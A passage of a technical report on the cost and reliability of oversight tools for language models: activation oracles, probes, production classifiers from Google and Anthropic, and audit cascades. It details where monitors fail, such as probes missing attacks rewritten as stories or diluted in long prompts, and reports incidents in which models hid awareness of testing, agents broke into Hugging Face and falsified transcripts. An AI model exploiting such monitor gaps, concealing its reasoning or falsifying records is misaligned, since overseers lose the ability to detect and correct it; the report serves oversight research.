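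Oracles can find information that appears nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle's training data included no activations from models trained in this way.

Natural language autoencoders need no questions or labels at all. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, describes how they work. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written description z, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both learn from the reconstruction error:

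loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A description that omits something important makes the reconstruction of the activations less accurate, so training rewards informative descriptions. In large models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Anthropic researchers used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model recognized that it was being tested in some cases, without mentioning this in its output.

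The compute depends on how many activations the developer describes. If each description is 100 tokens long, describing one activation from a 2,000-token response gives an R of 0.05, and describing one at every token gives an R of about 100. Running the second model to check each description would roughly double these figures (all calculated here).

### A description is not a measured effect

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on the results of interventions, but activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are trained without any interventions on the model under study. An oracle learns which words or facts go with an activation, and an autoencoder learns which descriptions allow a good reconstruction of the activation. Like a probe, either can correctly report information that the model never uses.

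Munigety shows that this gap can be wide in GPT-2 small, using learned features instead of written descriptions. Fifteen features responded very strongly to particular names in the name task described earlier. Removing one typically reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, from an average of 3.73. With all fifteen removed, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56).

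An overseer who reads that a model "believes the target is simulated" has a hypothesis about its behavior. Testing it requires changing the relevant activations or text and rerunning the model, as Anthropic did after its security exercise. The description can still save a lot of compute by helping the overseer choose which of many possible interventions to try first.

An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls text inversion. An overseer who already has the transcript gains nothing from such an answer. The secret-word results show that oracles can do more than this, but on ordinary transcripts it is hard to tell whether they are doing so. Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text inversion by writing training questions about the part of a model's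 reasoning that came after the activations, chosen so that the earlier text alone would not reveal the answer.

### Wrong answers and how to spot them

Oracles often give wrong answers without expressing any doubt. Karvonen and colleagues note that oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they frequently guess. Bauer and colleagues improved the training data, used activations from several layers and strengthened the signal that the oracle receives. Their oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, but still invented them frequently. According to Munigety, natural language autoencoders also make false claims about the text, at a rate that does not fall with more training. Their claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.

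*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether an overseer could tell an oracle's good answers from its bad ones. Four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters named secret words correctly between 17% and 65% of the time. The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, were not useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one example, where a model's secret word was "blue", the oracle gave a confidence of 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. One oracle's average confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

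Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. In the same example, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer, but only 10% agreed on the wrong one. Because the software reads the activations and question only once, the 20 answers raise R from 0.025 to 0.12 in the earlier case (calculated here). Scoring each possible answer directly works even better, and it more than doubled accuracy on some oracles. But the overseer must be able to list the possible answers in advance, which an overseer looking for an unknown problem can't do.

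Agreement among an oracle's samples is useful mainly for deciding which answers to discard. In another secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. The filter therefore kept about two-fifths of the oracle's correct answers (calculated here). For an overseer, the absence of a warning from a filtered oracle is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

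Some apparent failures come from how researchers ask the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle answered "No" in almost every case and scored 50%, which is chance. But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a randomly chosen true case than in a randomly chosen false one. The choice of layer can matter even more. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named 41% of the secret words from activations three-quarters of the way through the model, and 6% from those halfway through.

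### How learned predictors lose fidelity

Errors in the training labels can make a learned predictor wrong. Random errors cancel over many examples, as they do for Shapley values, but systematic ones do not. If a developer saves compute by labeling with attribution patching, the predictor will learn to underestimate the effects of saturated components. Backup components cause a similar problem even with exact labels, because a predictor trained on patches of one component at a time has no examples in which removing two together changes the output.

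Bad labels also make it hard to measure how good a predictor is. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that received the lowest possible score. Only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer, while in more than 40 the reference description was vague or wrong.

The predictor may also be too simple to capture the effect. On the larger math dataset, Nikankin and colleagues' simplest probe, a linear one that averaged the activations over all layers, was 73% to 78% accurate, while the version with a hidden layer and separate inputs for each layer was 80% to 83% accurate. The predictor that missed "not amazing" applied the same linear formula to each word's internal representation. More flexible predictors take more compute and usually need more labels, although here the extra compute is negligible compared with what the model itself uses.

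New kinds of input can cause larger losses. Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe learned features of Llama-3.1-8B, then asked them to describe ordinary activations. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation pattern would appear. The explainer trained from Llama itself scored 45 on unfamiliar features and 50 on ordinary activations, but the one trained from Qwen fell from 41 to 21. Testing only on features would have made the two explainers look nearly equal.

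A predictor can also keep recognizing a pattern after the pattern's effect has changed. When Munigety rephrased the prompts or used unfamiliar words, the name features in GPT-2 small still responded to the right names, but removing those features had much less effect on the answer. Finding this change took new interventions, because monitoring the activations would not have revealed it.

Finally, developers keep changing their models, though explainers may still work after small updates. An explainer built from Llama-3-8B was as good at describing the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, as one built from Llama-3.1-8B itself, and Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on versions of a model that had been trained further.

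Retraining an oracle after the model is updated can make it less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. These oracles named the hidden word 71% of the time when they had been trained on a model hiding a different word, and only 35% when trained on a model hiding the same word, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it, so that oracle still encoded the word but had learned not to report it.

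The effect was strongest in models that gave hints freely and whose only extra training was on the word game. In models trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and differed less, but retraining still did not reliably help. A developer who updates a model could keep the old oracle and ask it the same questions as the new one. This would double the compute per query, which is already small, and if the two oracles disagreed, that would be a good reason to run a real intervention.

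## Probes that run on every request

A linear probe can use less than a millionth of the compute needed to generate the response it monitors, while a language model that reads another model's activations uses at least a few percent, and often far more. Google and Anthropic have both built probes into systems that screen live traffic for dangerous requests. There is good evidence that such probes can raise useful alarms, but much weaker evidence that they explain what a model did.

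### From activations to one score

A server computes an activation for every token at every layer while it produces a response. A probe reads some of these numbers before the server discards them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation x at token t by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant b:

score at token t = w · x + b

Developers find w and b by running labeled texts through the model, such as requests that experts have marked as attacks or as harmless.

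The server needs one decision per request, so the probe has to combine thousands of token scores. Averaging them works badly on long texts. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but −0.9994 in a million-token prompt. Taking the highest score instead gives 5 in both prompts, but then any harmless token can trigger a false alarm. If the chance of that is 1 in 100,000 per token, and tokens are independent, false alarms occur on about 1% of 1,000-token prompts and on nearly all million-token ones (both examples were calculated for this report).

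An attention-based probe learns which tokens to count most:

score = Σ exp(q · y) × (v · y) / Σ exp(q · y)

Here y is a token's activation after a small network has compressed it, q sets how much the token counts, and v sets what it contributes. The server can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator, so each new token takes the same small amount of work however long the text is. But this weighting only postpones the problem of important tokens being diluted in long prompts. Ten tokens that each count 148 times as much as an ordinary one make up 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.15% in a million-token prompt (calculated here).

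### What a probe adds to the compute

The table compares several checks on the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The attention-based probe has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten attention heads. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| Check | Operations per token | R |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.0000005 |
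| Linear probe, all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.00002 |
| Attention-based probe, one layer | about 840,000 | 0.00005 |
| Separate language model, a tenth of the size | 1.6 billion | 0.1 |
| Separate language model, same size | 16 billion | 1 |

Running a second model of the same size doubles the compute of a request, not counting the compute needed to read its instructions and write a verdict. The probe figures are for a probe that runs alongside the model or on saved activations.

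Anthropic tested a monitor that adds as much compute as one layer of the model, or about 3% for a 32-layer model (R ≈ 0.03, calculated here). It detected harmful content slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%, but Anthropic had not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because an attacker and a security engineer may both ask a model to find weaknesses in code.

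The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on other kinds of text. One test used prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error also covers other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

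| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed rewritten attacks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
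| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

The first three rows show both problems with long texts. The probe that averaged its scores and the ordinary attention probe both missed almost every long attack. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but raised far more false alarms. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

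The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This keeps the rest of the text from diluting a short harmful passage, and a single odd token is usually averaged with nine normal ones. The probe handled long prompts well without being trained on any. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve them, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one with a similar overall error of 2.53%.

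The rolling probe did better overall than Flash-Lite and somewhat worse than Flash and Pro, though the uncertainties are wide. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. These models were given a written prompt but not trained on the task, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model trained as a classifier would do. Sending Flash the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone.

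A probe with these error rates shouldn't block requests by itself. If one short request in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 false alarms for every attack (calculated here). The probes' poor performance on rewritten attacks is also a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so an alarm concerns the request, not the model's response.

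### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic's first system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used separate language models to check inputs and outputs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute decides which cases go on to one that uses more. A linear probe reads every layer of the model while it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system refused 0.05% of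 queries. About 1 in 110 escalations therefore ended in a refusal (calculated here), so the low refusal rate depends on the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, nearly all of it for the second classifier.

Training this probe raised a problem that any live monitor has. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange start with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the training error at each token by

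weight at token t = exp(z at t) / Σ exp(z)

where z is the average score over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that already score as harmless then have almost no weight, and a confident false alarm has a lot. Using both the weighting and the averaging worked better than using either alone. With all layers, about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks got past the probe. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

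The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, so they were more accurate together. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the full system. Google's probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, which suggests that reading activations is not enough protection by itself, even if Anthropic is right that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output.

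### Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

An overseer who treats a probe's score as an explanation, for instance by taking a high score on a deception probe as the reason for a false answer, assumes that the model uses the information the probe detects. The model may never use it, but a developer who only wants to block dangerous requests doesn't need to know whether it does.

Developers can test this offline, by changing the activations along the probe's direction and rerunning the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test based on removal:

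1. Train a linear probe to detect a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, an activation h becomes h − (h · u)u.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its behavior changes.
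5. Compare this with removing the same number of random directions.

They applied the test to BERT, an older Google model that predicts words in a text. Removing basic part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 90%. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing them reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is too few to establish much.

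The random comparison matters because removing many directions can lower accuracy regardless of what they encode. Erasing grammatical relations between words required removing 738 directions, which reduced accuracy to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

Many later studies remove only the first probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can make information look unused when the model depends on it. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value in two places and the probe reads the first. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy, and so can the model. In tests on small models, new probes regained the original accuracy in nearly every case. In one model that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by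 0.02%, while repeating the removal until no probe worked destroyed almost all of it.

The other approach is to shift an activation instead of erasing part of it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They replace only the part of the first sentence's activation b that lies along the probe's direction u with the matching part from the second sentence's activation s:

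new b = b + (s · u − b · u)u

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this typically multiplied the odds of the second sentence's answer by about 31 (calculated here from the average change in log odds), while a random direction had almost no effect. So probes can find directions that the model uses. A direction trained on the results of interventions had a much larger effect, but such training can also force a model to produce arbitrary answers. After correcting for this, Arora and colleagues found that probes did better than the trained directions in all but the smallest models.

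### Recent tests

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that changes behavior most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, adjusting the strength of each intervention so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for changing behavior were closer than the best directions for detection to the difference between the two groups' average activations in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They calculated their directions from a formula, so the result may not apply exactly to trained probes.

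For example, suppose true and false statements differ by 1 unit on average along each of two axes, A and B. Statements of the same kind have a variance of 1 along A but only 0.01 along B. The best detector weights each axis by the average difference divided by the variance, so it weights B 100 times as heavily as A (calculated here). If the later layers use A, pushing the activation along the detector's direction will hardly affect them.

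Comparing the directions that detect and control a behavior can't replace testing an intervention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that one direction both detected and controlled whether a model wrapped JSON, a data format, in extra formatting. For other behaviors the two directions differed, and the angle between them did not predict how easily an intervention could change the behavior. Tiwari and colleagues also found that a probe's score and the model's behavior can depend on different features. Removing the features that only their truth probe favored shifted its score about five times as much as removing the shared features, even though removing the shared features had changed more of the model's answers.

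Sometimes a probe's direction has no measurable effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect false statements in several models, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions corrected none of them. Null results like this need to be interpreted carefully, because later layers can undo an intervention. *Stories in Space* (2026) attributes its own null result at a single layer to this, and reports that intervening at a range of layers did affect the output.

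Developers may be able to train probes that do better on these tests. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that a model's output is sensitive to only a small share of possible directions, equivalent to about 23 to 47 out of several thousand. Restricting probes to these directions made interventions along the probes 17% to 118% more effective in four models and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. But the sensitive directions change with the context, and pushing along the same direction can promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. A probe that passes a test on average may therefore provide little evidence about what caused a particular response.

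The tests add little compute per request because a developer runs them once per probe. Removing the probe's directions on 1,000 requests, and then each of ten sets of random directions on the same requests, takes 11,000 reruns. Spread over 100 million requests, that adds about 0.0001 to the average R (calculated here).

### An alarm, a predicted effect or a reason

The evidence for using probes as alarms is strong. Google and Anthropic measured error rates on realistic traffic, and in both cases the probe was useful as a first check but made too many mistakes to be used alone.

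Predicting a causal effect means predicting how the output would change if part of the input or the activations were different. An ordinary probe score doesn't do this, because the probe's training involved no such changes. Removing or shifting the probe's direction can give an average effect for similar requests. Only probes trained on intervention results, such as the one Nikankin and colleagues built for reasoning steps, predict effects case by case, and then only for the intervention in their training data.

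A number alone also doesn't give a person an explanation they can check. The rolling attention probe could offer slightly more, because the software can report which ten tokens had the highest score. A reviewer could read those tokens and judge whether the alarm makes sense. But the tokens would only show why the probe reacted, and the model might have responded as it did because of something else in the text. To find out, the reviewer would have to change the passage and rerun the model.

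### New topics and longer conversations

Probes do best on text like their training data. In a separate test on a 9-billion-parameter open model, Kramár and colleagues used 12 standard datasets covering ethics, news topics and truthfulness. The typical attention probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 97% of the time when training and test texts came from the same source. In the cyberattack study, where the texts came from different sources, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. The training data had only 41 examples of such attacks.

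Changes in wording alone may do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in tracking which person in a text has which obligation. In all six models, a probe trained once still spotted errors better than the model's own confidence did when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. When they made two changes together, the probe kept this advantage in five of the six. The task is narrow, though, and nobody was trying to fool the probe.

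The causal relationship may not hold even when a monitor still detects its target, as Munigety found with the name features in GPT-2 small. An offline causal test therefore needs its own checks on new kinds of text.

### Updated models and the price of retraining

A probe can lose accuracy when its model is trained further. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that this happened often, but that new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The updated model usually still represented the information the old probe had read, but in a slightly different direction. An update can do the most damage when it targets the probe's own subject, as training on privacy did to probes for private information.

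An update can also make a probe's alarm threshold outdated without making the probe worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and 0.1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the requests keep the same ranking, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.5% (calculated here). *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety disturbs old thresholds more than general training. Developers should therefore recheck the threshold after each update, even if a standard accuracy test shows no change.

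Repairing a probe may not require new labels. The same paper describes an earlier study that ran unlabeled texts through the old and new models and used the paired activations to convert one model's activations into the other's. This repaired all 111 outdated probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost accuracy or passed a modest fixed score. Running 10,000 texts of 2,000 tokens through both models takes as much compute as 20,000 requests (calculated here). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid repairs by describing each activation by its distances from the activations of a fixed set of example prompts. These distances may change less than the activations themselves.

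Full retraining doesn't take much compute either. If prompts average 2,000 tokens, retraining a probe for the 8-billion-parameter model with Google's recipe (about 3,200 prompts, 1,000 passes over the data and 100 random starting points) takes as much compute as about 53,000 requests, or roughly an hour on one H100 at 50% efficiency. Long prompts make retraining harder. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up 8 gigabytes, so the training data soon exceeds the processors' memory (all calculated here). Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts made training take 22 times the resources, so a probe that learns from short prompts and works on long ones is valuable.

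Human work is probably the larger expense. Experts have to label new examples when attackers change their methods. A developer who replaces the probe may also need to repeat some of the attack testing, which took Anthropic's testers about 1,700 hours.

The causal tests also need repeating when the model changes, because a probe's ability to detect something can carry over to a new model better than its direction's effect on behavior does. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models from three different developers, using conversions fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the directions for changing behavior kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their advantage, though most of the individual comparisons were inconclusive.

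## Choosing which responses to explain on a fixed compute budget

A developer can run a probe on every response, but with 1% of its serving compute it could resample the reasoning behind only about one response in 720,000. A random sample that small would almost never include a rare failure. Developers therefore use checks that take little compute to choose which responses to examine more closely, so failures that those checks miss go unexplained.

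### The methods compared

The table uses the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,000-token request from earlier examples, except in the last row, which uses a 144-sentence reasoning trace from a 14-billion-parameter model. Setup is measured in requests of the same size, and the transcoder figure is for Gemma 2 9B. The delays are this report's calculations and assume one H100 at 50% efficiency. The fidelity results come from several different models.

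| Method | What one run covers | R | Setup (requests) | Delay | Access needed | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based probe | One property of a whole request | 0.00005 | 53,000 | Almost none | Activations | Missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of rewritten ones |
| Activation oracle | One question about ten activations | 0.025 | 560,000 | Under a second | Activations | Named 17–65% of secret words |
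| Language-model monitor of the same size | A whole response | 1 | None | About a second | Text | Missed 8.6% of short attacks and 20.7% of rewritten ones |
| Attribution patching | One token | 3 | None | 0.2 seconds | Gradients | Average error of 7–69% for the largest effects |
| Attribution patching and 100 exact checks | One token | 103 | None | 7 seconds | Gradients | Exact for the shortlist, blind to the rest |
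| Exact patching of all 1,024 heads | One token | 1,026 | None | 1 minute | Activations | Exact for single heads, misses backups |
| Attribution graph, up to 4,096 features | One token | 4,100 | 190 million | 4 minutes | Gradients | Rank correlation of 0.72 with measured effects |
| Resampling, 100 rollouts per sentence | A final answer | 7,200 | None | 30 minutes | Text, including the reasoning | Changes under 14 points may be chance |

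The first three methods can pick out suspicious cases, but they don't produce causal explanations.

The rows for one token can't be compared with the rows for a whole answer. An attribution graph, which explains one token, has a lower R than resampling, but graphing every token of a 500-token answer would raise R to about 2 million (calculated here). An investigator who uses a one-token method has to choose which token to explain, such as the first one in a harmful command.

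### What a budget buys

If b is the oversight budget as a share of the compute used to serve all responses,

fraction of responses explained = b/R

When R is smaller than b, as it is for a probe, the developer can check everything.

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of responses, the chance that n random audits all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so it takes about 3 million audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a one-in-a-million failure. The next table applies both formulas to a service with 100 million responses a day and a budget of 1% (all figures calculated for this report).

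| R | Fraction explained | Explanations per day | Time to find a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 3 days |
| 3 | 1 in 300 | 330,000 | 9 days |
| 103 | 1 in 10,300 | 9,700 | 10 months |
| 1,026 | 1 in 103,000 | 970 | 8 years |
| 4,100 | 1 in 410,000 | 240 | 34 years |
| 7,200 | 1 in 720,000 | 140 | 59 years |

These times assume that an audit always recognizes the failure. If it recognizes only half of the cases, they double.

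If n audits find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A year of resampling 140 responses a day without finding a failure would rule out rates above roughly 1 in 17,000, but there could still be about 5,900 failures a day (calculated here).

Setup comes out of the same budget. On this service, training the transcoder would use 190 days' worth of the budget before producing the first graph. Long transcripts also use up the budget quickly, because both their length and their R are larger. Resampling one 100,000-token transcript takes about as much compute as 8.5 million of the 2,000-token requests, or more than eight days' worth of the budget (both figures calculated here).

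It makes more sense to look for failures with a method that has an R of 1 or less, and then explain the ones it finds. This works if the failure is visible in the text, but reading the response may not be enough to find it if the action looks harmless and only the reason behind it is bad.

### A four-stage cascade

Suppose 100 of every million responses are bad. A probe flags 5% of all responses, including 90 of the bad ones. A language-model monitor as large as the model being monitored reads the flagged responses, keeps 90% of the bad ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest. For each remaining response, attribution patching shortlists 100 components and exact patching tests them. Suppose the shortlist contains the main cause 80% of the time, and exact patching confirms it in 90% of those cases. These rates are invented, and the figures in the table are calculated from them.

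| Stage | Responses checked | R of the check | Compute used (requests) | Bad responses handled correctly so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 50 | 90 |
| Language-model monitor | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 81 |
| Attribution patching | 580 | 3 | 1,740 | 65 |
| Exact patching | 580 | 100 | 58,000 | 58 |

With f for the fraction of responses that a stage passes on and c for the share of bad cases that it handles correctly,

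average R = R₁ + f₁R₂ + f₁f₂(R₃ + R₄)

overall miss rate = 1 − c₁c₂c₃c₄

The average R is about 0.11, and the miss rate is 42% because 19 of the 100 bad responses never reach the third stage and another 23 get a wrong or incomplete explanation. The developer has to measure each c on the cases that reach that stage, because a monitor that catches 90% of all bad responses may do worse on the ones a probe flags.

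An R of 0.11 is 11 times the 1% budget. A monitor a tenth of the size would cut the second stage's compute to the equivalent of 5,000 requests, leaving enough to explain 48 of the 580 flagged responses, about 7 of them bad. With the same budget, random audits could explain 97 responses per million but would find only 0.01 bad ones on average, so the cascade would explain about 700 times as many bad responses (all calculated here). The smaller monitor would probably be less accurate, though. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 42% of rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash.

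A cascade for blocking requests can save more compute than one for explaining them. In the Gemini cascade described earlier, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This uses about a fiftieth of the compute needed to run Flash on every request. But the highest-scoring requests skip the second check, and those may be the ones an investigator most wants to explain.

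### What the first stage misses

In the example, the probe fails to flag ten bad responses, and no improvement to the later stages would catch them. The developer also can't find these misses in the cascade's records, which cover only flagged cases.

A random sample of the unflagged responses can be used to estimate the rate of bad responses among them. Ten bad responses among 950,000 is a rate of 1 in 95,000, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 285,000 extra readings. If the small monitor does these readings, they add about 0.3% to the compute used to serve 10 million responses. Estimating the rate to within about a third requires finding around ten bad responses, which takes about 950,000 readings. All of these figures were calculated for this report.

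A developer can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. For example, it could read one in 10 of the responses just below the probe's threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest, then count each bad case in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 10,000. The estimate will still be too low if the monitor misses the same kinds of bad responses as the probe.

Another check is to run the detector on known failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, ran a monitor that detects cheating in evaluations on examples that people had found by hand. The institute still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Failures that people have already found may be easier to detect than the ones they haven't.

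Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company initially missed an incident because the AI agent it used to select transcripts for scanning overlooked a set of them. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which they believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, they came across the overlooked set and found a fourth incident in it.

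The wider scan that followed was a cascade in which software first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. The first stage could be simple because an attack on an outside system usually leaves an address in the transcript, but deceptive reasoning leaves no such reliable trace.

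### Obstacles in deployed systems

Software that serves a model to users normally discards most activations once it no longer needs them. Saving one list of activations per token and layer for 100 million requests a day, each 2,000 tokens long, would take about 52 petabytes daily, while the text would take less than one terabyte. It makes more sense to save the text and recompute the activations for the few cases that someone investigates, which adds only 1 to R. A probe, however, has to run inside the serving software, because recomputing activations for every request would raise its R from 0.00005 to 1 (all figures calculated here).

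Serving a model also doesn't require gradients, so a developer who wants them usually has to run a second copy in research software. That copy needs far more memory. The stored activations for a 100,000-token transcript would alone take about 520 gigabytes (calculated here), unless the software recomputes some of them. If the serving copy uses lower numerical precision to save compute, the two copies may also give slightly different outputs.

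Even the same copy of the model may not reproduce a response exactly. Processors can round differently depending on which other requests they handle at the same time, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word when two candidates are almost equally likely. If this happens once in 10,000 tokens, a 2,000-token response comes out identical 82% of the time, and a 100,000-token transcript almost never does (calculated here). Patching avoids the problem by feeding the recorded text back in instead of generating it again. Resampling needs the same starting conditions, but it doesn't need to reproduce the response exactly.

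The developer therefore has to keep a record of those conditions, including its own hidden instructions and the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August, so a service that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left to investigate. Privacy rules or contracts may require the developer to delete users' conversations that soon. Keeping only flagged responses for longer doesn't help with failures that the first stage missed.

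Developers also have to keep the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR could not query the main model, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out every method in the table that requires rerunning the model. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. An intervention that starts from a falsified transcript tests a situation that never occurred.

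Outside auditors can resample reasoning if the developer lets them read and edit it. Patching and gradients require access to the model's weights or a developer willing to run the auditors' code. If the developer runs the code, the auditors have to trust that it was run on the right model.

### Audits before release

Compute constrains auditors less before release, because they can choose a limited number of test cases. Explaining 1,000 responses at R = 1,000 takes as much compute as serving a million requests, or 1% of one day's traffic on the service above (calculated here).

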